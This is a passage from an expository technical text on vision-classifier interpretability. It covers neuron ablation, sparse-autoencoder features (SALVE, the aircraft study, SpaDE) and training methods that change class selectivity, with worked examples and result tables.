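Some neurons are active on every image, so setting them to zero is not the same as having them detect nothing. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, and its weight is 0.5 higher for *duck* than for *hen*. Setting it to zero lowers the duck score by 2 to 3 relative to the hen score on every photograph, and could make the network classify many ducks as hens. Setting it to its mean of 5 changes the difference between the scores by at most 0.5. The neuron does little to distinguish one photograph from another, and setting it to zero does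 damage mostly by removing a constant that the rest of the network depends on.

Setting a neuron to its mean output isn't always better than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, while Amjad and colleagues found it slightly less damaging in a few cases. Many neurons in late layers output zero for most images, so the mean is an unusual value for them.

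Some studies, including those of Zhou and Meyes, set a neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero instead of its output. This usually has the same effect, but if a batch normalization step follows, it can turn the zero into a non-zero value that is the same for every image.

### Object or background

Ablation can show that a network uses a neuron, but not what the neuron detects. The ski resort neurons look sensible because snow and mountains belong to a ski resort, but the workers who labelled ImageNet features judged a mountain neuron to be spurious for *Alpine ibex*. If removing that neuron lowered accuracy on ibexes, the drop would indicate that the network uses it to recognize them, but not whether it responds to the goat or to the mountain.

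Removing a neuron reveals more when the effect is measured separately on photographs with and without the usual background, provided that one measures the logit gap. In the duck classifier, removing the water neuron lowers the gap by 3.0 for the duck on water and does not change it for the duck on grass. Removing the bill neuron lowers it by 2.5 for both. Accuracy alone would suggest the wrong answer, because removing the water neuron causes no ducks to be misclassified, while removing the bill neuron causes errors only for ducks on grass. With real photographs, a more careful test would put the same duck on different backgrounds and measure the gap on each before and after removing the neuron.

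## Finding and editing sparse features

Switching off a neuron removes its response to everything that activates it, which may be as varied as the cats, foxes and cars in the example from *Feature Visualization*. Researchers call neurons with such varied responses polysemantic. To find units with more consistent responses, some researchers break a layer's activations into features that don't have to correspond to single neurons.

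### Why one neuron may carry several meanings

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. A network may need to represent more visual patterns than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each pattern its own mixture of neurons, called a direction. This causes little confusion as long as only a few of the patterns appear in any one image.

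Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three patterns. Bird bills produce activations of (1, 0), water (0, 1) and reeds (0.6, 0.8). The second neuron responds to both water and reeds, so switching it off damages the layer's representation of both.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three patterns from the activations. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns the activations $h$ into feature activations $s$, and a decoder, which turns those back into an approximation of $h$:

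$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e), \qquad \hat h = Ds + d$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the constants $e$ and $d$ to minimize

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_l |s_l|$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, keeps the features faithful to the original activations. The second, the sparsity penalty, favours descriptions with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

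For an image of reeds, the activations are (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could describe them as 0.6 of bills plus 0.8 of water, with a penalty of 1.4$\lambda$, or as 1 of reeds, with a penalty of $\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the smaller penalty favours reeds. The penalties are comparable only because all three directions have length 1. If their lengths were unrestricted, the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every $s_l$ and doubling every direction. Many versions therefore limit the length of the directions.

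Training uses no class labels, and the features have no names. Researchers have to work out what each one detects, using much the same tools as they use for neurons.

### SALVE

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses sparse features to edit a classifier permanently. The main experiments use a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, and the autoencoder takes the 512 activations of the penultimate layer as input. Its encoder has no ReLU, so each feature's activation is a weighted sum of neuron activations and can be negative. Such an encoder couldn't separate the three patterns in the two-neuron example, because any third weighted sum would be a mixture of the other two. With 512 neurons and ten classes, this limit may not matter much.

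To find the features for a class, Flovik averages each feature's activation over the class's images and ranks the features by the absolute value of the average. Features that are rarely active, or whose sign varies from image to image, rank low. In this network, each class has one feature that is much stronger than the others.

Flovik then makes two kinds of picture. Activation maximization for the "golf ball" feature starts from noise, produces circular shapes, and ends with the dimpled texture of golf balls. The other method, Grad-FAM, marks where in a photograph the feature's activation comes from. It works like Grad-CAM, but uses the gradient of the feature's activation instead of the gradient of a class logit:

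$$G_l(x,y) = \Big|\sum_j \beta_{lj}\, f_j(x,y)\Big|$$

Here $f_j(x,y)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at one position, and $\beta_{lj}$ is the average gradient of feature $l$ with respect to that neuron's map. In the last convolutional layer before pooling, $\beta_{lj}$ is the encoder's weight from neuron $j$ to feature $l$, up to a constant factor, so the result is a class activation map with the feature's encoder weights in place of the class weights. Because of the absolute value, a region that lowers the feature's activation looks the same as one that raises it.

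In a photograph of a golf ball, the strongest feature covers the ball, another covers its dimpled surface, and two weaker ones mark parts of the golf club. Singla and Feizi's workers would probably have called the last two spurious for *golf ball*, since the club is a separate object.

### Scaling the output weights

To suppress or enhance a feature, Flovik changes the weights from the penultimate layer to the class scores:

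$$w'_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\max(0,\; 1 \pm \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to neuron $j$, taken from the decoder, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A minus sign suppresses the feature and a plus sign enhances it. The weights can shrink to zero but never change sign.

The scaling factor depends on the neuron but not on the class. Scaling all of a neuron's outgoing weights has the same effect as scaling its activation, so the edit also weakens or strengthens any other features the neuron carries. With a large enough $\alpha$, suppression becomes ordinary ablation of every neuron the feature contributes to.

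Suppressing the "church" feature lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other nine classes. The same was true of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Flovik also tested a photograph from outside the dataset that showed both a church and a golf ball. The network classified it as *church*, but the prediction changed to *golf ball* when Flovik either suppressed the church feature or enhanced the golf ball feature.

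Two other methods, ROME and activation steering, removed the church class about as well. ROME is a method for editing facts in language models, which Flovik adapted to change the output weights using a single photograph. Activation steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a feature's direction while the network runs. Subtracting a large constant from the church logit would also have worked, without using any features. The near-zero accuracy therefore shows that the edit is selective, but it is weak evidence about what the feature represents.

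A "tower" feature is active for both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, and enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network recognizes some older, column-shaped pumps by this feature, while it can also recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws moved slightly in the opposite direction to accuracy on petrol pumps, which Flovik attributes to a spurious negative correlation between towers and chain saws. Another possibility is that some of the rescaled neurons also carry features that matter for chain saws.

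As with ablation, the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the church feature responds to the building or to the sky around it, because these tests all use unaltered backgrounds.

### The critical suppression threshold

Flovik also measures how strongly one has to suppress a feature before the evidence for the class disappears. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class $k$ after suppression is

$$z'_k(\alpha) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|)\,h_j$$

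The critical suppression threshold is the smallest $\alpha$ for which this is zero. As long as no factor has reached zero, the logit falls in a straight line, which gives an estimate:

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{kj} h_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\, w_{kj} h_j}$$

In an invented example, a class has two neurons with weights of 2 and 1, activations of 3 and 2, and feature contributions of 0.5 and 0.1. The logit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The denominator is 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2, so the estimate is 8 / 3.2 = 2.5.

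| $\alpha$ | First neuron's term | Second neuron's term | Actual logit | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −24 |

The first term reaches zero at $\alpha = 2$ and stays there. In the straight-line estimate, it keeps falling and reaches −1.5 at $\alpha = 2.5$, where it cancels the second term. The actual logit doesn't reach zero until $\alpha = 10$, so the estimate is a lower bound.

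Flovik calls the estimate a lower bound in general, but this is guaranteed only if no neuron lowers the logit. If the second neuron had a weight of −0.5 and a feature contribution of 1, the estimate would still be 2.5, but the logit would reach zero at 2.

Flovik therefore also calculates the threshold numerically, by searching for where the logit changes from positive to negative. This search would exclude the image in the table, whose logit reaches zero but never becomes negative. The published thresholds may also leave out some of the images that are hardest to suppress.

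The prediction changes as soon as another class has a higher logit, whether or not the correct class's logit has reached zero. Flovik compares the threshold with the value of $\alpha$ at which accuracy on the class falls to 50%. The two agree well for the ResNet-18 but are further apart for the vision transformer, probably because a competing class overtakes the correct one well before the correct class's logit reaches zero. The straight-line estimate is also poor for the vision transformer, because some of the factors have usually reached zero by the time the logit does.

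Flovik interprets a low threshold as a sign that the class depends heavily on its main feature. But the threshold also depends on the feature's scale, since doubling every $c_j$ halves the threshold. The autoencoder's loss doesn't limit the length of the directions, so two classes could have different thresholds partly because their features' directions ended up with different lengths in training.

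Ten autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features but gave nearly identical suppression curves. The classifier's training made more difference. The hardest classes to suppress varied between copies of ResNet-18, so a class's threshold depends partly on the particular training run. Flovik could suppress every class almost completely when the classifier was trained with batches of 8 to 16 images, but only some classes when the batches had 64 to 128.

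On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the features overlapped more across classes. One was strongly active for *baby*, *boy* and *girl*. Another was active mainly for *aquarium fish*, and suppressing it lowered accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the other classes fell little at moderate suppression strength and more at high strength. Activation steering with the same feature gave similar results, so Flovik attributes them to the autoencoder rather than the editing method. Flovik tested only the ResNet-18 on this dataset.

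### Marked regions and removed features in aircraft photographs

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) found much weaker effects. The classifier, a ConvNeXt, distinguishes 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder reads the last feature stage before pooling, where each photograph has 49 positions with 768 activations each. It describes each position with 8,192 features and reconstructs 99.8% of the variance.

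The study examined eight features, chosen by hand because they were easy to interpret. For each feature, it took the 50 image patches that activate it most and tested two changes. The first blurred the patch and its neighbours, a square of up to 3 by 3 positions. The second left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero at all 49 positions. The table shows how each change affected the correct class's margin over the highest-scoring other class.

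| Main pattern | Most common family in the 50 patches | Margin lost by blurring | Predictions changed by blurring | Margin lost by removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (housings under the wing) | A330, 36% | 6.29 | 54% | 0.00 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 5.69 | 4% | 0.11 |
| Area around wing and engine | Boeing 747, 100% | 4.62 | 22% | 0.35 |
| Struts between a biplane's wings | DH-82, 98% | 3.37 | 6% | 0.19 |
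| Average of all eight features | – | 4.91 | 22% | 0.11 |

Removing a feature never changed a prediction, even when the feature was selective for one class. All 50 of the landing gear feature's top patches show a Boeing 737, but the classifier barely relies on that feature to recognize one.

As a control, blurring random regions of the same photographs lowered the margin by 1.11 on average and changed 4.5% of predictions. The marked regions clearly matter more than random ones, but this may partly be because they lie on the aircraft, while a random region can fall on sky. Random regions near the edge of the image are also smaller, because the image border cuts off part of the square. Blurring parts of the aircraft that the feature doesn't mark would have been a stricter control.

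None of the eight features matched a single part cleanly. Those for landing gear also responded to nearby engines or the lower fuselage, and those for windows sometimes responded to the surrounding body. The study describes some features as combinations of a part and its context. The context here is mostly aircraft, partly because the photographs were cropped closely for the study. The study didn't test whether the landing gear features also respond to the runway.

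### Why the two studies differ

The kind of edit probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the feature in the two-neuron example has an activation of 2, so it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the first neuron and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the second. Removing the feature, as the aircraft study does, leaves the neurons with activations of 2 and 1.8 and lowers the logit from 8 to 5.8. The logit can't fall further because the remaining activity doesn't come from this feature. SALVE's edit can lower the logit to zero because it also removes what other features contribute to the same neurons.

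The strength of the edit also matters. Flovik increases $\alpha$ until the class disappears, and the steering method can likewise subtract more of a feature than the image contained, whereas the aircraft study removes only what was there. A direct comparison would set SALVE's church feature to zero once and measure the margin, which Flovik doesn't report.

The studies also edit different layers. SALVE works after pooling, where each feature has one value for the whole photograph and feeds directly into the class scores. Each aircraft feature has a separate value at each of 49 positions. Removing a feature only at its strongest position lowered the correct logit by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 for removing it at all 49.

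The number of classes is unlikely to be the main reason, since SALVE could suppress *aquarium fish* among 100 classes. The number may still contribute, because ten easy classes can each have a dominant feature, whereas telling apart 70 similar aircraft probably takes many small cues.

Finally, an autoencoder with 8,192 features may divide one pattern among several of them, so each would look dispensable when removed alone, as with redundant neurons. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder and set all of an image's active features to zero at once, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 61% to 1.7%. This test is extreme because it removes nearly everything the autoencoder has recorded about the image. Removing small groups of related features, which the aircraft study proposes as future work, would be more informative.

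### How well single features match a class

Different autoencoders can find different features in the same activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each autoencoder design can isolate only patterns arranged in a certain way.

| Autoencoder | Which features become active | What it assumes about the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those whose weighted sum is above zero | A flat boundary separates each pattern from the rest |
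| JumpReLU | Those whose weighted sum is above a threshold | The same |
| TopK | A fixed number with the highest sums | Patterns differ in direction and all need equally many features |
| SpaDE | Those whose stored example points are closest to the activations | Patterns lie at a distance from each other |

SpaDE is the team's own design. Its feature activations must add up to 1, so when one increases, the total of the others decreases. The number of active features can vary from image to image.

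To measure how well a feature matches a class, the team uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 only if the feature is active for the whole class and nothing else. On artificial data, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had features that scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no feature scored above 0.5 for a cluster that a line couldn't separate. SpaDE had features that scored 1 for both clusters. The team built this dataset to show the difference, so it doesn't show how often real classes are arranged this way.

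They then trained all four designs, with 200 features each, on Imagenette activations from DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without class labels. SpaDE's best features matched every class better than the other designs' best features did, with a perfect score of 1 for *tench*, *English springer*, *French horn* and *gas pump*. The scores of the ReLU and JumpReLU features varied from class to class.

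Gale and colleagues found no hidden neuron in AlexNet that came close to a perfect match. But they searched across 1,000 classes, and Imagenette has ten. The hypothetical neuron from the section on measuring responses, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would have an F1 score of 0.90 with ten classes and 0.15 with 1,000.

A feature can also match a class perfectly without detecting the object. DINOv2 represents each photograph by 261 vectors, most of which belong to small patches of the image. If the score counts all of them, a feature must be active even on patches that show the angler or the grass to score 1 for *tench*. However, Hindupur and colleagues find that some SpaDE features separate foreground from background, and others mark parts such as fins or eyes.

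Chatzoudis and colleagues give more detailed evidence for two features, using photographs of 200 bird species. For each species, they counted how many photographs activate each feature.

| Feature 511 | Photographs | Feature 3067 | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 97% | Ringed kingfisher | 60% |
| Heermann gull | 93% | White-breasted kingfisher | 40% |
| Herring gull | 83% | Belted kingfisher | 30% |
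| Mallard | 77% | Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 23% |
| Least tern | 77% | Laysan albatross | 13% |

Both features respond to more than one species. Feature 511 is active for gulls and similar seabirds, and almost never for warblers, buntings or hummingbirds. The team describes it as a grey upper side with white underparts. For feature 3067, the team suggests a white throat with dark eyes, which unrelated species share. For most of the species listed, feature 3067 is active in only a minority of photographs, so even if the description is right, the feature is inactive for many birds that fit it.

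These counts are more informative than top-activating images would be, because they include the photographs in which the feature is inactive. But the feature could still be responding to the background, since gulls, terns and mallards are all often photographed on or near water. The mallard also fits the description of grey and white plumage less well than the gulls do. However, feature 511 is active in only 10% of the photographs of red-breasted mergansers, which are also water birds, so water alone is an unlikely explanation.

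Chatzoudis and colleagues warn that features useful for reconstructing an activation, such as background, texture and pose, may not help to identify the class. Amplifying all of an image's active features raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.1% to 64.5%. When they used the true labels of similar training images to choose which features to amplify, accuracy rose to 82.0%. Most of that gain probably comes from the labels, because using them to adjust CLIP's activations directly, without an autoencoder, gave 81.9%.

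## Training networks to have more or fewer class-targeted neurons

Researchers can't tell from ablation whether a network needs to learn class-targeted neurons, so they change how it is trained. They penalize or reward selective neurons, tie each neuron to a class, or alter the training images. If a network trained to have few selective neurons is as accurate as an ordinary one, the task doesn't require them.

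### Penalizing selectivity

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos add the selectivity index to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\bar s$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\bar s$ is the network's mean selectivity index, averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers so that late layers don't dominate just because they have more neurons. Training minimizes $L$, so a negative $\alpha$ makes neurons less selective and a positive $\alpha$ makes them more selective. The average excludes the output layer, whose neurons must be selective for the classifier to work.

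They trained 20 networks for each value of $\alpha$. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The third column gives the index as the ratio between a neuron's response to its preferred class and its average response to the others.

| $\alpha$ | Mean index | Corresponding ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 2.1 | 51.6% |
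| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | About the same as ordinary training |

Accuracy fell below that of ordinary training only when the mean index dropped below about 0.10. The two-point gain did not appear in the other networks. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when selectivity was 2.5 times lower. It lost about two points when selectivity was close to zero, at 20 times lower. A version of VGG-16 lost about half a point when selectivity was five times lower.

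A network can tell classes apart without selective neurons because small differences add up. Suppose 100 neurons each have a mean activation of 1.2 on ducks and 1.0 on every other class, which gives each a selectivity index of only 0.09. If each neuron's weight is 0.5 higher for *duck* than for *hen*, together they raise the *duck* score relative to the *hen* score by, on average, 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 more on duck images than on hen images.

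The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single neurons into combinations of neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of neurons with the highest selectivity. Averaged over the network, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity around. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed. This is expected, because the class scores are themselves weighted sums of the last layer's activations. The penalty therefore removed class-targeted neurons from those layers but left class-targeted directions, which sparse autoencoders are used to find.

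Rewarding selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, and accuracy was only about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. Most neurons were still active on at least 80% of images at a value of $\alpha$ that had already lowered accuracy, so the drop didn't happen because neurons got a high index by being inactive on nearly all images, which would have made them useless.

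The results are harder to interpret because the term used the index computed on each small batch of images. With 200 classes, a batch probably contains very few images of each, so the term may have penalized any strong difference between images, including differences unrelated to class.

Mainly because of these results, Leavitt and Morcos suspect that class selectivity in single neurons is a "red herring" and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. In a follow-up, they found that networks with less selective neurons were more robust to natural image corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks.

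### Selective neurons early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, investigate why networks learn selective neurons if they don't need them. The earlier experiments mostly kept the penalty constant throughout training. This study varied when it began, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a strong penalty of $\alpha = -20$.

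When the penalty applied from the start, the network was clearly less accurate and had not caught up after 60 passes through the training data. When the penalty began after five passes, the network was almost as accurate as one without it. Starting the penalty after a single pass also did little harm, so the first pass seems to matter most. Selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the first pass.

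An accurate network with low selectivity in these layers can exist, because training produced one when the same penalty started later. Applying the penalty early seems to keep training from reaching such a network. But when the team switched the penalty off after four passes, the network recovered by about the twentieth.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network at the start of training behaves almost like a single linear layer, so late layers can use crude class signals from early ones as a shortcut. In support, they found that activations in early and late layers were much more alike in the first few passes than later. Another possibility is that a penalty this strong disrupts learning that has barely begun. With $\alpha = -1$, starting the penalty early made little difference. Rewarding selectivity in the first few passes also reduced accuracy, so the network seems to learn a suitable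 amount of selectivity without help.

The team also removed neurons at different stages of training. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage in the first few passes than later, but even then it did less damage than removing random neurons. In the last group of layers, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

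Most class-targeted neurons are probably in that last group, where the mean index settles at about 0.7. The early-training study didn't apply its penalty to this group, so it doesn't test whether the late selective neurons are necessary. It does explain why selective neurons appear in early layers, where they look like leftovers.

### Filters for particular classes

Other researchers try to make neurons more class-specific so that people can understand them more easily. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, do this for the last convolutional layer. They add a table with an entry between 0 and 1 for every pair of a filter and a class, and the network learns the entries together with its weights. Training alternates between two kinds of pass:

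1. In an ordinary pass, the network classifies the image with all its filters.
2. In a gated pass, it multiplies each filter's activation map by the filter's entry for the image's correct class. For a photograph of a duck, only filters with a high entry for *duck* get through.

Every filter must have an entry of 1 in the table for at least one class. A penalty keeps the total of all entries low, so most other entries shrink towards zero. Similar classes can share a filter, and a class can have several filters. The finished network doesn't use the table, so it needs no labels to classify new images.

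On CIFAR-10, each of the 64 filters ended up with an entry for a single class, and accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%. The ImageNet network had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes, too few for each class to have its own.

The table doesn't prove that a filter responds only to its class. In the gated pass, the correct label determines which filters are open, so the open filters reveal the label. If only the duck filters are open, the network can predict *duck* as long as they are active at all, even if they would be just as active on a hen. The ordinary passes, where all filters are open, train the network to tell the two birds apart.

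Liang and colleagues therefore also measured the mutual information between each filter's activation and its best class. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.11 to 0.16. A filter that identified one of ten equally common classes perfectly would score about 0.33, so the trained filters carry roughly half that much information.

### Assigning every neuron to a class

In *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, Loverich (2026) goes further and assigns every neuron in every learned layer to a class before training. The networks learn through a version of Hebbian learning, which changes a connection according to the product of the activities at its two ends. This replaces the gradients that nearly all classifiers use.

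Within each class's group of neurons, only the most active ones pass on their outputs. The class score is the average squared activity of those neurons, added up over the layers. If the correct class doesn't beat the highest-scoring wrong class by a sufficient margin, the training rule adjusts the weights of both classes' neurons and leaves all other classes unchanged. It multiplies each input to a neuron by the neuron's output, and counts the product as positive for the correct class and negative for the wrong one. For example, an input of 2 and an output of 3 give +6 or −6. The rule averages these products over a batch of images and moves the weight a small step in the resulting direction.

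The networks reached about 98.2% on MNIST and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. Loverich also computed the class scores from one layer at a time.

| Layers in the score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56.9% | 11.2% |
| Second | 91.6% | 32.6% |
| Third | 98.1% | 72.0% |
| All three | 98.1% | 80.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the first layer does barely better than guessing, which would give 10%. Each of its filters covers only 3 by 3 pixels, too few to show a cat. A first-layer "cat" neuron therefore belongs to the class only because it was assigned to it, and its activity gives almost no information about whether the image contains a cat. It is still useful, because later neurons of every class receive its output. The rule trains the layers on their combined score, so the single-layer figures may be lower than each layer could reach alone.

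Squaring the activities also makes the neurons harder to interpret. An activity of −2 adds as much to the class score as +2, although later layers receive the two values with opposite signs.

### Few features per class

Another way to make a classifier easier to interpret is to omit most of the connections to the class scores. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) represents each class by five neurons of the penultimate layer. The team starts with a trained ResNet-50 and uses an optimization program to select 50 of the layer's 2,048 neurons and assign five to each class. The program favors neurons whose activations correlate with their classes and that differ from each other, and no two classes may have the same five. The team then fixes these assignments and trains the rest of the network further.

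All the weights are 1 or 0, and there are no biases. If two classes share four features, the logit gap between them is the activation of the first class's remaining feature minus that of the second's. In the ImageNet version, *Rottweiler* and *Doberman* differ only in a feature for the head. The network should confuse the two when the head is hidden, and the team shows photographs where it does.

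The table compares accuracy on 200 bird species, 196 car models and ImageNet. PIP-Net, an earlier design, also uses few features per class but does not tightly limit the total number of features.

| Network | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Features per class | Features in total (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| The same features, five per class | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 5 | 809 |
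| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | – | 11–12 | 731 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 5 | 50 |

The second row shows that just cutting an ordinary network's connections lowers its accuracy a lot. The features have to adapt, and after further training, five per class are nearly enough.

These features are the opposite of class-targeted neurons. There are only 50 features and each class uses five, so each feature is used for an average of 20 of the 200 bird species, or 100 classes on ImageNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues do this deliberately because they object to features that are used for only one class.

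### Does a class-specific neuron only restate the label?

Their objection is that a feature that detects a whole class explains nothing, because the class is then "represented" by itself. For example, the output neuron for *duck* is as closely tied to the class as a neuron can be, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes ducks. If a neuron one layer earlier did the same thing, its ability to detect ducks would still need explaining.

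To measure how much a design has this problem, the team calculates the share of each feature's total activation that comes from its top class. On bird images, this share averages 24% for PIP-Net, 3% for QPM and 2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Some PIP-Net features get 99% of their activation from a single class.

But the measure can't distinguish a detector for the whole class from a detector for a part that only this class has. If one bird species has a unique crest, a crest neuron will be active for that species alone, yet it explains a good deal about the classification. PIP-Net uses about 12 features per species, and they respond at different places in the image, so some could be detectors for separate parts.

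The objection therefore applies to only some class-specific neurons. One way to identify them is to compare a neuron's activation across images of the same class. If a duck neuron is equally active on every duck photograph, whatever is visible, it provides no information beyond the label. But if it becomes inactive only when the bill is hidden, that is evidence that the network recognizes ducks partly by their bills.

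A feature shared between classes can't simply duplicate one class label, but it can still respond to the background, since a neuron that responds to water could help identify 20 species of water bird. In the main bird experiments, the team cropped the photographs to the bird, which removes much of the scenery. They also tested a version of the dataset in which each species has one kind of background in training and random backgrounds in testing. Accuracy improved when they changed the selection to favour neurons that respond near the centre of the image.

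### Removing backgrounds from the training images

A more direct way to stop neurons from learning the background is to remove it from the training images. Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) did this in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* to get clearer pictures from activation maximization. *VITAL* instead changes how the picture is made, without changing the network.

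The experiment used PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 classes in which people have outlined the objects. The team trained four copies of ResNet-18 for 100 passes on different versions of the images. They then used activation maximization to make a picture for each class output, with the same simple penalty on large pixel values for all four networks. The accuracy figures are for unedited photographs.

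| Training images | Accuracy | What the class pictures look like |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.8% | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for *potted plant* |
| Background replaced with black | 83.6% | Ears and eyes for *cat*, an orange pot and green leaves for *potted plant* |
| Background replaced with random noise | 79.0% | Slightly sharper edges, but no recognizable cats |
| Half unedited, half with black backgrounds | 88.8% | Recognizable objects, along with what they seem to sit or stand on |

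Training on any of the three edited sets lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 6 to 16 percentage points. The paper concludes that the edited images improved accuracy, with the mixed set doing best, but this is true only of accuracy on the training images, which was above 99% for every network.

Part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from unfamiliarity, because two of the networks were never trained on images with normal backgrounds. Losing context may also matter, since a sofa in the background is some evidence for a cat. However, Core Risk Minimization, which adds noise outside the object in some training images, slightly raised accuracy on ordinary photographs.

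Black and noisy backgrounds both remove the scenery, but only black ones led to clear pictures, so removing the context can't be the whole explanation. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that noise makes the object's edges harder to find. Black backgrounds give every object a crisp outline that it lacks in a normal photograph. The network may have learned to rely on these outlines, which would make its pictures clearer without making it better at recognizing real cats.

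The evidence for clearer pictures is also limited to the team's own description of examples. They did not ask other people to identify the objects or measure picture quality in any other way, and they acknowledge that such tests are still needed. They visualized only class outputs, so the study doesn't show whether hidden neurons stopped responding to the background.

### From altered networks to ordinary ones

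A training experiment can show that a certain kind of network is possible, but an ordinary network may work differently. The low-selectivity ResNet-18 learned to classify images without selective neurons. An ordinary ResNet-18 may still depend on its selective neurons, even if it could replace them after retraining. For the same reason, the cat picture from the network trained on black backgrounds can't show which features the standard network uses to recognize a cat.

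How researchers change selectivity also affects accuracy. Rewarding a high selectivity index quickly lowered accuracy, even when Leavitt and Morcos applied the reward only to the last three layers. Liang's gates also made late filters more class-specific, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed. The reward pushes every neuron to be more selective, while the gates let classes share filters and only have to make classification possible. The finding that more selectivity hurts accuracy may therefore apply only to one kind of training pressure.

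Ordinary networks also differ in how class-targeted their neurons are. PyTorch, a widely used software library, distributes two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that the average share of a neuron's activation that comes from its top class is 0.6% in the older set and 7.4% in the newer one. A classifier that uses 1.1 features per class reaches 66% accuracy with the newer weights, while one that uses five per class reaches 58% with the older weights. A finding about class-targeted neurons in one network may therefore not hold for the other, even though both have the same architecture and classes.

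Finding out whether a particular network relies on class-targeted neurons requires testing that network. Leavitt and Morcos propose a test that needs no retraining, which compares the effect of switching off single neurons that respond to a feature, such as curves, with the effect of switching off the mixture of neurons that responds to it. If switching off the mixture hurts performance more on images with curves, the network relies more on the mixture than on any single neuron.
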